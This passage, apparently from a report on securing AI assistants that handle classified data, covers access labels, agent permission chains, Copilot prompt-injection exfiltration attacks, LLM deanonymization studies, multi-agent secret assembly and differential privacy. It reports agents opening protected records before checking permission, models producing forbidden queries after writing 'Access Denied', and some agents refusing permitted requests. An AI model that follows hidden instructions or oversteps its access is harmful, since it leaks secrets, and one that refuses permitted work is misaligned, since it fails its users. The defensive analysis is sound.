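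The search index can reveal information about hidden documents even when the filter withholds their text. Many keyword search engines give rare words more weight, using a formula such as ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the library and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a code name appears in one of 10,000 reports, which gives it a weight of ln(10,000), or about 9.2. If it also appears in 39 reports the analyst is not allowed to read, the weight falls to ln(10,000/40), or about 5.5. An analyst who can see the scores could tell that hidden reports use the name, and roughly how many. A separate index for each label avoids this.

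Caches are another way for information to cross between compartments. To save time and money, a system may store an answer and reuse it when somebody asks a similar question. If the software matches only the wording of the questions, an analyst without admission to TK could receive an answer written for a colleague who has it. The cache has to match the users' access rights as well. German also mentions caches on the AI provider's side, which may be visible to the provider's own staff.

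Long-term memory needs the same access controls as a document library. Suppose the fictional supply assistant worked in the patrol planners' enclave and saved a note about a planner's project. The note's label must include the PATROL compartment, and the software must check the planner's current rights each time it loads the note. Otherwise a planner who moved to another job would keep getting help based on patrol schedules. Wiping the session, as in German's example, avoids the problem, but the user has to explain the task again every time.

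Logs need labels too, and investigators must be able to rely on the logs' contents. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot drew criticism in September 2025 for a glitch that allowed false audit logs.

### Agents and the rights of their users

An agent often has more access than any one of its users. A program with broad authority can end up using it for someone who lacks that authority, even when that person is honest. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem.

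Suppose a clerk who has not been admitted to the SONAR compartment asks the supply assistant why a submarine's spare parts are late. The assistant passes the question to a maintenance agent, which is allowed to read sonar fault reports. If the database checks only the maintenance agent's access, it opens a report from the SONAR compartment, and the clerk may receive an explanation based on that report even though each program stayed within its own permissions.

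The remedy is to limit each request to information that the user and every agent in the chain may all see. If R stands for a set of access rights, the rule is

R(request) = R(user) ∩ R(agent 1) ∩ R(agent 2) ∩ … ∩ R(agent n).

A request that passes from a user through one or more agents gets the lowest level among them and only the compartments they all share, as for two people at one screen. The clerk and the supply assistant are both at (Secret, { }), and the maintenance agent is at (Secret, {SONAR}), so the request may use only (Secret, { }) documents. Adding an agent can narrow the request's rights but never widen them. If only the last agent's rights counted, a user could gain access to a compartment by reaching an agent that has it.

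The user's rights alone aren't enough either, since a supply assistant isn't entitled to patrol schedules just because the patrol planner using it is cleared to see them. An agent with all of its user's rights could also do more harm if hidden text in a document redirected it.

A failure in Copilot shows why the agent's own limits matter. Companies can label an e-mail confidential and set a rule that bars Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized such e-mails anyway if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in a February 3 notice, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft then released a fix.

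Microsoft said in its defense that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", as quoted in TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that this misses the point because the AI itself lacked authorization. The intersection rule supports the objection, because the users had the right to read the messages but Copilot didn't. According to a report on GMX, a support site for England's National Health Service (NHS) suggested that the error had affected the service, though the NHS told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed.

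Applying the rule requires each request to carry the original user's identity in a form that no agent can alter, such as a digitally signed message, and the database, not the agent, has to check it. An agent that runs overnight without a user present still needs a named person whose rights it may use. Long chains may have too few rights to do the job. An authorized official could then approve a narrow release, such as letting the maintenance agent tell the clerk a delivery date without the reason for the delay.

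### How well models apply access rules themselves

Developers could leave these checks to the model by giving it the rules and the user's role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about databases. Each database had four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables. The model had to write a database query if the role permitted it and refuse otherwise.

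They scored refusals with F₁, which combines the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. A perfect score is 1. On the harder of two sets of databases, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when it wrote the query and checked the rules in one step, and 0.85 when a second copy of the model did the checking. The score for Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 0.55 to 0.82 when GPT-4o mini did the checking.

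The two-step method was less reliable with longer policies, scoring 0.90 with short ones (about 2,700 characters on average) and 0.69 with long ones (about 22,700). Training helped mainly on databases like those in the training data, where a fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 0.93. The same model scored 0.66 on the harder set. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway.

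These are old, mostly small models, and newer ones would probably do better. In a more recent test, reported in *LLMAC*, Zisad (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to make access decisions and measured an accuracy of 98.5%, which still means 150 wrong decisions in every 10,000. The test also used invented requests based on seven rules for a homework system. In both experiments, the researchers produced the answer key with an ordinary program that applied the rules exactly. Where such a program exists, an agency has little reason to have a model approximate it.

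Some conditions, such as whether a customer has agreed to share a record, are harder to write down as labels. Zhao and Lin (2026) tested current agents on such conditions in *DEPUTYBENCH*. They placed each of 100 requests in two versions of a simulated company. Company policy permitted the request in only one version, and the agent had to look up the fact that made the difference. To pass, the agent had to do the permitted work and avoid any violation in both versions.

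The best of 11 model configurations, OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time, nearly tied with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%. Astra refused or put off 32% of the permitted requests. Neon completed 92% of them, but in 34% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before finding out whether it was allowed to. It then always refused to carry out the forbidden action.

| Requests | GPT 6.2 Astra passed | Gemini 4 Neon passed |
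|---|---|---|
| 42 with restrictions on reading | 72% | 10% |
| 58 without them | 51% | 95% |

Across all the models, 78% of violations in the forbidden cases were premature reads like Neon's, and four in five of those reads happened at the agent's first step. Only 9% of violations were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence. Zhao and Lin chose and hardened the tasks partly based on which ones models failed, so the scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. In a separate set of tasks that they fixed in advance, four models passed 31% to 86% of the tasks with restricted records. With a short checklist of what to verify, they passed 97% to 100%.

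Under need-to-know, reading a record too early is a leak even if the agent then refuses the request, because the secret is already in its context and probably in a log. If the database enforced the same conditions, the record would stay closed unless they were met, and the order of the agent's steps wouldn't matter. Zhao and Lin likewise treat an agent's judgment as an addition to technical controls, not a replacement for them. A model can usefully refuse a suspicious request, but its approval should never open a document that the software would otherwise withhold.

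### Hostile text in permitted documents

Permissions do little against an attack that works through documents the user is allowed to read. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed what they called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, one in which the victim didn't have to open or click anything. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that e-mail along with confidential files and send some of their contents to the outsider. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and said no customers had been affected.

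Similar flaws have kept appearing. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one from June 2026 that required a single click. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers too, so customers had nothing to install, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Kritiek zero-daylek in Microsoft 365 Copilot gedicht*. On December 3 the security company Cato Networks published three more zero-click attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knew of no real attacks that had exploited them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

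A filter on reading couldn't have prevented these leaks, because the employee was allowed to read both the e-mail and the files. Bell and LaPadula's writing rule addresses this danger by barring an assistant that has read a confidential file from sending anything to an outsider's server. This protection also depends on the software that enforces it. In the attacks that Cato published, a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

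Classified networks are harder for an outsider to reach, and data has fewer ways out of them, but a disloyal employee could still plant hostile text there. Enforcing the writing rule also inconveniences users. A planner whose assistant had read a patrol schedule would have to start a fresh session, without the schedule, to write to anyone outside PATROL.

### The Army's command system

The US Army found a more basic failure in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Defense company Anduril leads its development with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, warned in an internal memo that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote,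 adding that the Army couldn't see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that any authorized user of the Army's NGC2 system could open all its applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that no log recorded what they did. The system also ran third-party applications that the Army hadn't checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. An AI assistant on this version of NGC2 could not have relied on the platform's permissions to keep compartments apart, because they gave every user the same access.

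The companies disputed what the memo implied about their products. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process that had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. The Army said it had mitigated several of them, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to how the concerns had been raised, saying "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," as quoted in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

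The program has since moved from prototypes to delivery. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, still in partnership with Palantir, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August every application had to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers could use it in operations, and that security teams were scanning new software continuously. These checks can find flaws in an application's code, but even flawless code can show a document to the wrong person if the permissions are wrong.

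## Can an AI system work out what was withheld?

Correct permissions stop people from opening a protected document, but not from deducing what it contains. An inference channel is a way to deduce a protected fact from information one is allowed to see. A clerk who can't open the fictional navy's patrol schedule might still guess from the food going aboard that a submarine is about to sail. AI makes these channels easier to use because a model can compare thousands of records, which no clerk would have time to do.

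An AI system may also make the deduction without being asked. A post on a Canisius University blog describes a simple test. The writer invented two creatures, the Omigar and the Drevil, and gave ChatGPT an article about each. When a question drew on both articles, ChatGPT answered that Omigars might dislike the Drevils' barking, which neither article mentioned. The post then considers a model with reports of troop movements, sensor readings from the same area and dates, and technical documents about the sensor. The model could combine them into facts that no analyst had thought of and nobody had classified. Software that follows the highest-label principle would give such a conclusion the highest label among its inputs, which may be too low.

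### Three clues and a departure

Suppose the supply assistant doesn't have the patrol schedule, and a particular submarine has a 5% chance of sailing in any given week. The assistant sees three ordinary records: a large order of fresh food for the boat, a rush order for air-purifying chemicals, and a crane booking at the boat's pier. Suppose each record is five times as likely in a week when the boat sails as in a week when it doesn't.

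Bayes' theorem gives the new estimate. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and each independent clue multiplies the odds by 5:

(1 ÷ 19) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ÷ 19, or about 6.6 to 1.

The probability is therefore 125 ÷ (125 + 19), or about 87%. One clue alone would have raised it to 21%, and two to 57%. All three records carry the label (Secret, { }), yet together they come close to revealing a Top Secret fact.

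The calculation assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether the boat is sailing, which may not be true. If the depot books a crane and orders chemicals whenever it receives a large food order, whatever the reason for the order, the second and third records add nothing and the estimate should stay at 21%. If each adds a little, say by multiplying the odds by 1.5, the estimate is 37%. An assistant that treated such records as independent would be far too confident.

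Correlation can also make the clues stronger. Suppose when a boat isn't sailing, extra food is usually for a reception on board and extra chemicals are usually for a long repair. A boat under repair can't hold a reception, so the two orders together leave few explanations other than a departure. If the pair is 100 times more likely before a departure, rather than 25 times, the three clues raise the estimate to 96%.

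A security officer can count past weeks instead of working out whether the three records are independent. If all three appeared together in ten weeks, and the boat sailed in eight of them, the combination has correctly predicted a sailing 80% of the time. That count is more useful than judging each record separately, although ten weeks is a small sample.

### What a gap can reveal

Withholding information can create a new clue, because people may notice that it is missing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. Scientific Russia's *georgij flerov* adds that physicists who had previously worked on fission had no new articles either.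 Flyorov concluded that their governments were secretly working on atomic weapons and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. The Nuclear Museum also lists a letter that year to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project.

The missing authors strengthened Flyorov's case, because physicists who had merely lost interest in fission would have published on something else. But they could have moved to other war work, such as radar, so the silence didn't prove that anyone was building a bomb. Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British, but the German effort stayed small and never came close to a weapon.

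The same thing can happen in a database. Suppose the navy hides a boat's food orders from the supply assistant whenever the boat is about to sail, and that orders are missing in 1% of other weeks because of clerical delays. A missing order is 100 times more likely before a departure, so it raises the estimated chance of a departure from 5% to 84% (100 ÷ (100 + 19)). This one gap is nearly as informative as the three clues together. The navy would do better to hide the boat's orders every week, since a permanent gap gives no information about any particular week.

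### How totals reveal individual records

Agencies often share totals when they can't share the records behind them, but a few exact totals can be enough to recover the records. Suppose an analyst may not ask whether a particular boat is at sea, but may ask how many of any two are. For boats A, B and C, the answers are one for A and B, one for B and C, and two for A and C. Boats A and C must therefore be at sea, and B must be in port.

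Making the answers inaccurate can protect the withheld information only if the errors are large enough. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) modeled a database as a list of n secret bits, each 0 or 1. An attacker can ask how many bits in a chosen set are 1s, and each answer may be off by some amount. They proved that unless the errors are roughly as large as the square root of n, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost the whole database.

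For example, a guess at a database of 10,000 records might be wrong about 1,000 of them. For a random half of the records, the total calculated from this guess will typically differ from the true total by about √1,000 ÷ 2, or 16. If the system's answers are always within 5 of the truth, any guess that misses a true total by more than 10 can be ruled out, so a few random questions will usually eliminate this one. After enough questions, only nearly correct guesses remain. Dinur and Nissim's method finds one of them without trying every possible database.

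*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the textbook version of this result: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." A shared assistant that summarizes hidden records for hundreds of people gives many answers, and an attacker can have an AI agent write the questions. Small databases are especially hard to protect. The theorem concerns large databases and doesn't give an exact error for a small one, but for a fleet of 16 submarines the square root is 4, and a count that may be off by four boats isn't much use to anyone planning their supplies.

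### Facts that models inferred from training

A model can also draw inferences during training, when there may be no written reasoning to inspect. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), an early demonstration, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distances and directions between known cities and five others identified only by code names such as "City 50337". Asked afterward which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred, for example to choose a typical food from the hidden city's country.

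In another test, the researchers trained models on individual coin flips and checked whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of training examples contained the answer. All 8 versions of GPT-4 and 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 gave probabilities that correctly identified the coin.

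The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter yet in safety-critical settings. They had also built each training set around the hidden facts, while in a real archive the hints would be scattered among unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both models are now very old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a similar difference with another kind of inference. After learning descriptions of fictional chatbots, GPT-4o could work out which one had produced sample replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

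### Naming people from scattered details

Much of the research since then tests whether models can identify anonymous people. This resembles the problem an agency faces when it protects a human source by replacing their name with a label such as SOURCE-17.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the direct identifiers from each profile, summarized the rest, and had the agent search the web for the person. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost $1 to $4. The researchers caution that these users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their real names aren't trying to hide.

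They also measured how identification improves as details accumulate. In one test, the system matched people across film forums using only their opinions of films, and it guessed only when confident enough that 90% of its guesses would be right. It identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. As with the three supply records, details that reveal almost nothing alone can reveal much more when combined.

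An agent may make such links during innocent work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person appearing in both. In one version, the user asked only a harmless analytical question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77% of cases, and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates were 92% and 85%.

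Telling the models to protect privacy worked well in this test but made them less useful. With the harmless question, Claude's rate fell to 7%, and its task completion fell from 97% to 92%. When the user named a person to look for, Claude's rate fell from 98% to 3%, but its task completion fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5 lost much less usefulness. These tests used cooperative instructions and small tables, and the privacy instruction did not remove the model's ability to make the connection.

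The newest results come from models given even less information. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text with no web access, list of suspects or other writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. In a test on 2,000 of the reviews, adding the conference's public list of reviewers raised the rate from 55% to 76%.

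To identify a writer, the model has to know that person's other work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 76% of cases when it had rated itself very familiar with that person, and in none when it had rated itself completely unfamiliar. It identified who wrote 69% of comments by the most active Reddit users, but only 2% of those by users with no recent activity in the same forum. Its stated confidence was also a good guide to whether it was right. On recent public texts, answers it gave with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time.

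### Assembling a secret from several agents

An agency may give each department its own agent and its own data, so that no agent holds a whole secret. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether an attacker could learn the secret by combining what the agents hold. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a table that was harmless on its own. For example, one agent could match customer numbers to names, another could match the numbers to purchases, and a third had insurance claims. By questioning them in turn, the attacker could learn that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition had bought heart-monitoring equipment.

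When the agents reasoned only about their own data, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped the attacker in 34% of the sensitive scenarios and GPT-5 in 71%. The attacker was a modest open model, Qwen3-32B, but the researchers gave it a correct plan listing which questions would lead to the secret, which real attackers might not have. The results therefore show how well agents resist an attacker that already has a good plan, but not how often attackers would find one.

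An attacker with a capable agent may be able to make the plan too. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of an agent combining a social media user's posts with a conference's public list of accepted papers. The user had hidden the personal details in a screenshot of an acceptance e-mail, but the posts mentioned that it was a first paper, discussed food near campus, and displayed the user's city. The agent can use this information to search the conference list for the author, although no single source connects the account to a name.

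### How far the results transfer to classified data

None of these experiments used classified data, and no public study appears to measure how often models deduce real secrets. Some of the results should transfer to classified settings better than others.

A model's ability to name a writer from a single text depends on its familiarity with the writer's public work, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a covert source who has published nothing. It is more relevant to an academic who joins an intelligence agency and writes unsigned assessments, or a foreign scientist whose own words appear in a report. An agency could also make a model familiar with its officers' writing by fine-tuning it on years of their signed reports.

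An AI system on an isolated network can't search the web for a match, which removes much of what made Lermen and colleagues' agent effective. But a user can still bring in outside knowledge, or memorize the clues and take them out. Matching two sets of records also doesn't require web access. Ko and colleagues showed this with film ratings from 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers. Given just two of a customer's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 56% for a method specialists had designed for the task. Travel and payment records in a government archive could connect SOURCE-17 to a name in the same way.

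AI systems are also getting better at deduction, which is bad for anyone who relies on it being difficult. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified 31%.

### Removing correlated data

An agency can remove the clues along with the secret. In the submarine example, suppose the navy wants to keep the estimate at or below 10%. The remaining clues can multiply the odds by at most 2.1, so even one clue with a factor of 5 is too many. The navy would have to remove the food order, the chemicals and the crane booking, the records the supply assistant exists to handle.

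Knowing which data to remove is also hard. *Connecting the Dots* left out every known city within 2,000 kilometers of a hidden one, so that nearby landmarks would not make the answer easy. The models still located the hidden cities from distant ones. Filtering documents out of a model's training data has the same weakness, since it removes statements of a fact but may leave scattered evidence for it.

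Paraphrasing a text removes clues to its writer in the style, but not those in the subject. Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase anonymous texts to disguise their writers. On conference reviews from six researchers, the paraphrasing cut the rate at which Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each named the correct writer from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Replacing the text with something much shorter can hide the writer better. In a separate test on 34 papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 76% of the time from the full text. When asked to suggest two researchers who worked on the problem, it included an author 53% of the time from the title and abstract alone, and 12% of the time from five keywords. A tearline that gives only a warning is therefore safer than a long extract with the names removed.

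Sometimes the agency can break the connection and keep the data. If the depot delivered the same food to every boat every week, the deliveries would no longer reveal whether a boat was sailing, but a lot of food would be wasted.

### Noise and the privacy budget

Differential privacy can protect the records behind a system's answers as well as a model's training data. The discovery of reconstruction attacks led directly to it. The system adds random noise to each answer, and the method sets how much. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers,

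P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S).

Epsilon (ε) measures the possible loss of privacy. The smaller it is, the less the answers can depend on what the record contained. When a system gives several answers, their ε values add up, so an agency can set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and have the system stop answering when it reaches that limit.

In the submarine example, a budget of ε means that all the answers together can multiply the odds that a particular boat is sailing by at most e^ε, provided the boats' records are independent. The table starts from the 5% estimate and assumes that the system answers ten questions of the form "How many boats will sail?", splits the budget evenly among them, and adds the standard noise for counts.

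| Total budget (ε) | Highest possible estimate | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 20 boats |
| 1 | 13% | 10 boats |
| 3 | 51% | 3.3 boats |
| 4.8 | 87% | 2.1 boats |

A privacy budget of 4.8 allows an attacker to learn as much as the three supply records would reveal. A budget of 1 gives good protection, but it adds an average error of 10 boats, which makes the counts useless for a fleet of 16. The same error would hardly matter in a count of 100,000 uniforms. Differential privacy therefore suits large populations, and the US Census Bureau used it to protect the results of the 2020 census. It is less suited to the many military secrets that are about a few ships, sites or people.

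The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If three submarines always sail together, learning about any of them reveals the other two, and a budget of 1 protects the group no better than a budget of 3 would protect a single submarine. A fact about the whole fleet, such as a general preparation for war, gets no protection, because the method is designed to reveal such overall patterns.

Differential privacy also cannot control what an attacker already knows. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, point out that attackers have sources outside the database, such as newspapers and medical studies. Someone who knows that Boat 7 carries twice the fleet's average load can calculate its load from the average, even if Boat 7's own record was never in the database. Differential privacy guarantees only that including a record adds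 little to the risk.

The budget would be hard to apply to an assistant in regular use. It has to cover all users together, since they may share what they learn, and it doesn't reset each month. After the last permitted question, the system must either refuse everyone or disclose more than the agency had decided to accept. The mathematics also applies to defined calculations, such as counts and averages, and there is no equally simple way to add noise to a written intelligence summary and keep it both private and true.

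### Keeping track of past questions

Software can compare each new question with what the user has already learned. If a user has received the total for boats 1 to 10, the software refuses to give the total for boats 1 to 9, because subtracting one from the other would reveal the figure for boat 10.

Patil and colleagues tested a looser version of this idea, in which language models judged the danger. The table shows the share of sensitive scenarios in which the agents stopped the attacker, then the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

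| What each agent considers | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also forbidden combinations and past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also what the questioner may know and want | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Histories pooled among all agents, which then vote | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

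A record of past questions helped GPT-5 a great deal but did little for Qwen and Gemini, which needed prompting to think about the questioner's purpose. That prompting made them refuse more harmless requests. Both models struck a better balance when agents pooled their histories and any agent could block an answer. Even so, the best combination, Gemini with pooled histories, both stopped the attacker and answered the matching harmless question in only 62% of the paired scenarios. That isn't good enough to protect a compartment, although newer models might do better.

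Pooling histories also creates a problem for need-to-know. An agent in the SONAR compartment can't share its answers with one outside it, so the software that compares their answers has to run in an enclave with access to both. The software's record would gradually collect the combinations the agency is trying to prevent.

Tracking also fails if users work together. One clerk can ask for the total for boats 1 to 10, another can ask for the total for boats 1 to 9, and together they can subtract to get the figure for boat 10. The software could treat the agency's 200 users as a single person, but then one user's innocent question might block another's work for the rest of the year. And no query history includes what people learn away from the system, such as what they learn by seeing food arrive at the pier.

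### Refusals that don't depend on the secret

A refusal can reveal the information it is meant to protect. If the assistant says "I can't discuss that" only when Boat 7 is about to sail, and otherwise says that the boat is staying in port, the refusal reveals the departure. To keep the departure secret, the assistant has to refuse the question every week, even when the boat is staying in port.

The leak can be less obvious when software tracks past questions. Suppose a user has learned that the largest fuel order among boats 1 to 5 is 90 tons, and now asks for the largest among boats 1 to 4. An answer of 90 wouldn't reveal boat 5's order, but a lower answer would show that boat 5 ordered the 90 tons. If the software checks the true answer and refuses only when it is below 90, the refusal reveals boat 5's order too.

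The remedy is for the software to base its decision to refuse only on information the user already has. Given what the user knows, the second question could have a dangerous answer, so the software refuses it whatever the true figures are. The user could have predicted this refusal, so it reveals nothing new. The drawback is that the software must refuse every question that might have a dangerous answer, including many that would have been safe to answer.

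This rule is a reason not to have a Top Secret model check a Secret model's answers. The Canisius post points out that if the checker reports that an answer contains Top Secret information, the Secret system has received Top Secret information. Even a reply of "blocked" would reveal to a user that a guess was right, and the user could keep submitting guesses. The checker would need to apply fixed rules about which subjects an answer may cover, without consulting the secret facts.

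An assistant that never receives the patrol schedule meets the requirement, since its refusals can't depend on a schedule it doesn't have. But its refusals could still depend on what it has deduced from the supply records, so its operators need to have it refuse all questions about departures, including those it has no evidence about.

### Cover stories at lower levels

Some databases go further and store a false answer. They use polyinstantiation, a technique from the 1980s, to keep different records of the same item at different labels. For Boat 7, the record at (Secret, { }) might read "in port for maintenance", while the one at (Top Secret, {PATROL}) reads "at sea". The software shows the clerk the Secret record and the patrol planner the Top Secret one.

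Hiding a record can reveal that it exists. Suppose the database holds only the Top Secret record, and a clerk who can't see it tries to create an entry for Boat 7. If the software replies that an entry already exists, the clerk learns that somebody is hiding one. Polyinstantiation prevents this because the software accepts the clerk's entry and stores both. A cover story also leaves no gap like the one Flyorov noticed.

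The false record has to agree with everything else the user can see. A boat in port for maintenance should have mechanics, spare parts and a berth, and its crew should be eating ashore. A person might overlook a missing parts order, but a model that compares all the depot's records could easily find the contradiction. The navy could add false parts orders, but each one creates more facts that have to match.

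The story also becomes a clue if the navy keeps using it. Suppose the navy reports maintenance every time Boat 7 sails, and real maintenance takes up 10% of the other weeks. A maintenance report is then ten times as likely before a departure as in other weeks, so it raises the estimated chance of a departure from 5% to 34%. To avoid this, the navy would have to vary its stories or sometimes report maintenance when the boat is idle in port.

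Meanwhile the supply assistant would act on the false story. It might cancel the food order for a boat about to spend two months at sea, and a planner with access to the true record would have to notice and correct the mistake without explaining why. For an AI system that acts on its data, a blank field and a standing instruction to keep every boat stocked would often be safer than a convincing false entry.

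## When do harmless facts become classified together?

The three supply records that pointed to a submarine's departure were each only Secret, but the departure was Top Secret. In the United States, an official can classify such a collection at a higher level than its parts, under a rule called classification by compilation. The rule works best for collections that people assemble slowly, such as a report or a database, but an AI system can assemble a new one every time it answers a question.

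### The test in Executive Order 13526

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an official classify individually unclassified items as a group if the group "reveals an additional association or relationship" that no single item reveals and that meets the order's usual standard for classification. Under that standard, the government must own, produce or control the information, and its subject must be on the order's list, which includes military plans and intelligence sources. The official must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

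Suppose an army base has three unclassified records about a company of engineers: a leave calendar that is blank after March 3, a purchase request for arctic tents, and a fuel booking at a northern airfield. Together they suggest when the company is leaving and where it is going, and an official could classify the set because it reveals a military plan. If the purchase request already gave the date and the airfield, combining the records would reveal nothing new, and the official would have to classify the request itself.

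Only an original classification authority, an official with the power to classify information for the first time, can make such a decision. DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells these officials to consider possible compilations in advance and list them in a security classification guide. A guide sets out which facts about a program are classified, at what level and for how long. The manual also applies the rule to information already classified, so several Secret items can become Top Secret together, as in the submarine example.

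Any cleared person who writes a document can then apply the guide. If the writer finds a revealing combination that no guide covers, the order's implementing regulation requires an original classification authority to decide whether to classify it. The agency has 30 days to decide, and the writer must protect the combination in the meantime.

The 2009 order, Executive Order 13526, still appears to be in force. In March 2026, DoD's *Information Security Policies* web page listed the manual on marking documents as guidance under that order, and no later order appears to have replaced it.

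The order generally doesn't apply to compilations by private citizens. In 2003 Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, used public sources to map the fiber-optic cables that connect American businesses. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told the Washington Post that Gorman should get a grade for his dissertation and then burn it. Under the DoD (2012) information security manual, officials can't classify independent research by someone without access to related secrets unless the government acquires rights in it or the researcher asks for protection. The government would usually face the same limit if a private company's AI system worked out a military secret from public sources, but it could classify the same compilation if a Pentagon system had produced it.

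### The phone-book problem

Database security researchers in the 1980s often used the example of an intelligence agency's phone book. A single employee's number is unclassified, but the agency treats the whole book as classified. In 1988 the computer scientist Thomas Hinke distinguished collections that are sensitive because of their size, which he called cardinal aggregation, from those that are sensitive because someone can infer a new fact from them.

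A rule based on the size of a collection is hard to write. Suppose the book has 10,000 numbers and the software gives each person no more than 100. The 101st number is not obviously more dangerous than the 100th, and 100 people could still assemble the whole book by sharing their results. The software would also have to keep a permanent record of every number it gave each person.

The DoD manual on classification guides tells officials not to classify a collection "merely because the compiled data represents a significant amount of information." They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and the collection must reveal something that its parts do not. An agency's phone book could pass this test. If it lists people by office, it might show that the agency has 60 Korean linguists, up from 20 the year before.

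In 1989 Teresa Lunt, another database researcher, argued that many aggregation problems are about a sensitive link between items. Designers can store that link separately and label it. The agency could then leave the names and numbers unclassified and classify the column that shows each person's office.

An AI system's library of 100,000 Secret documents doesn't become Top Secret just because it is large, but losing all of them would do far more damage than losing ten. An agency can address that risk by keeping the library in a separate enclave or limiting bulk copying, without raising the classification of every document.

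### Marking one answer from the supply assistant

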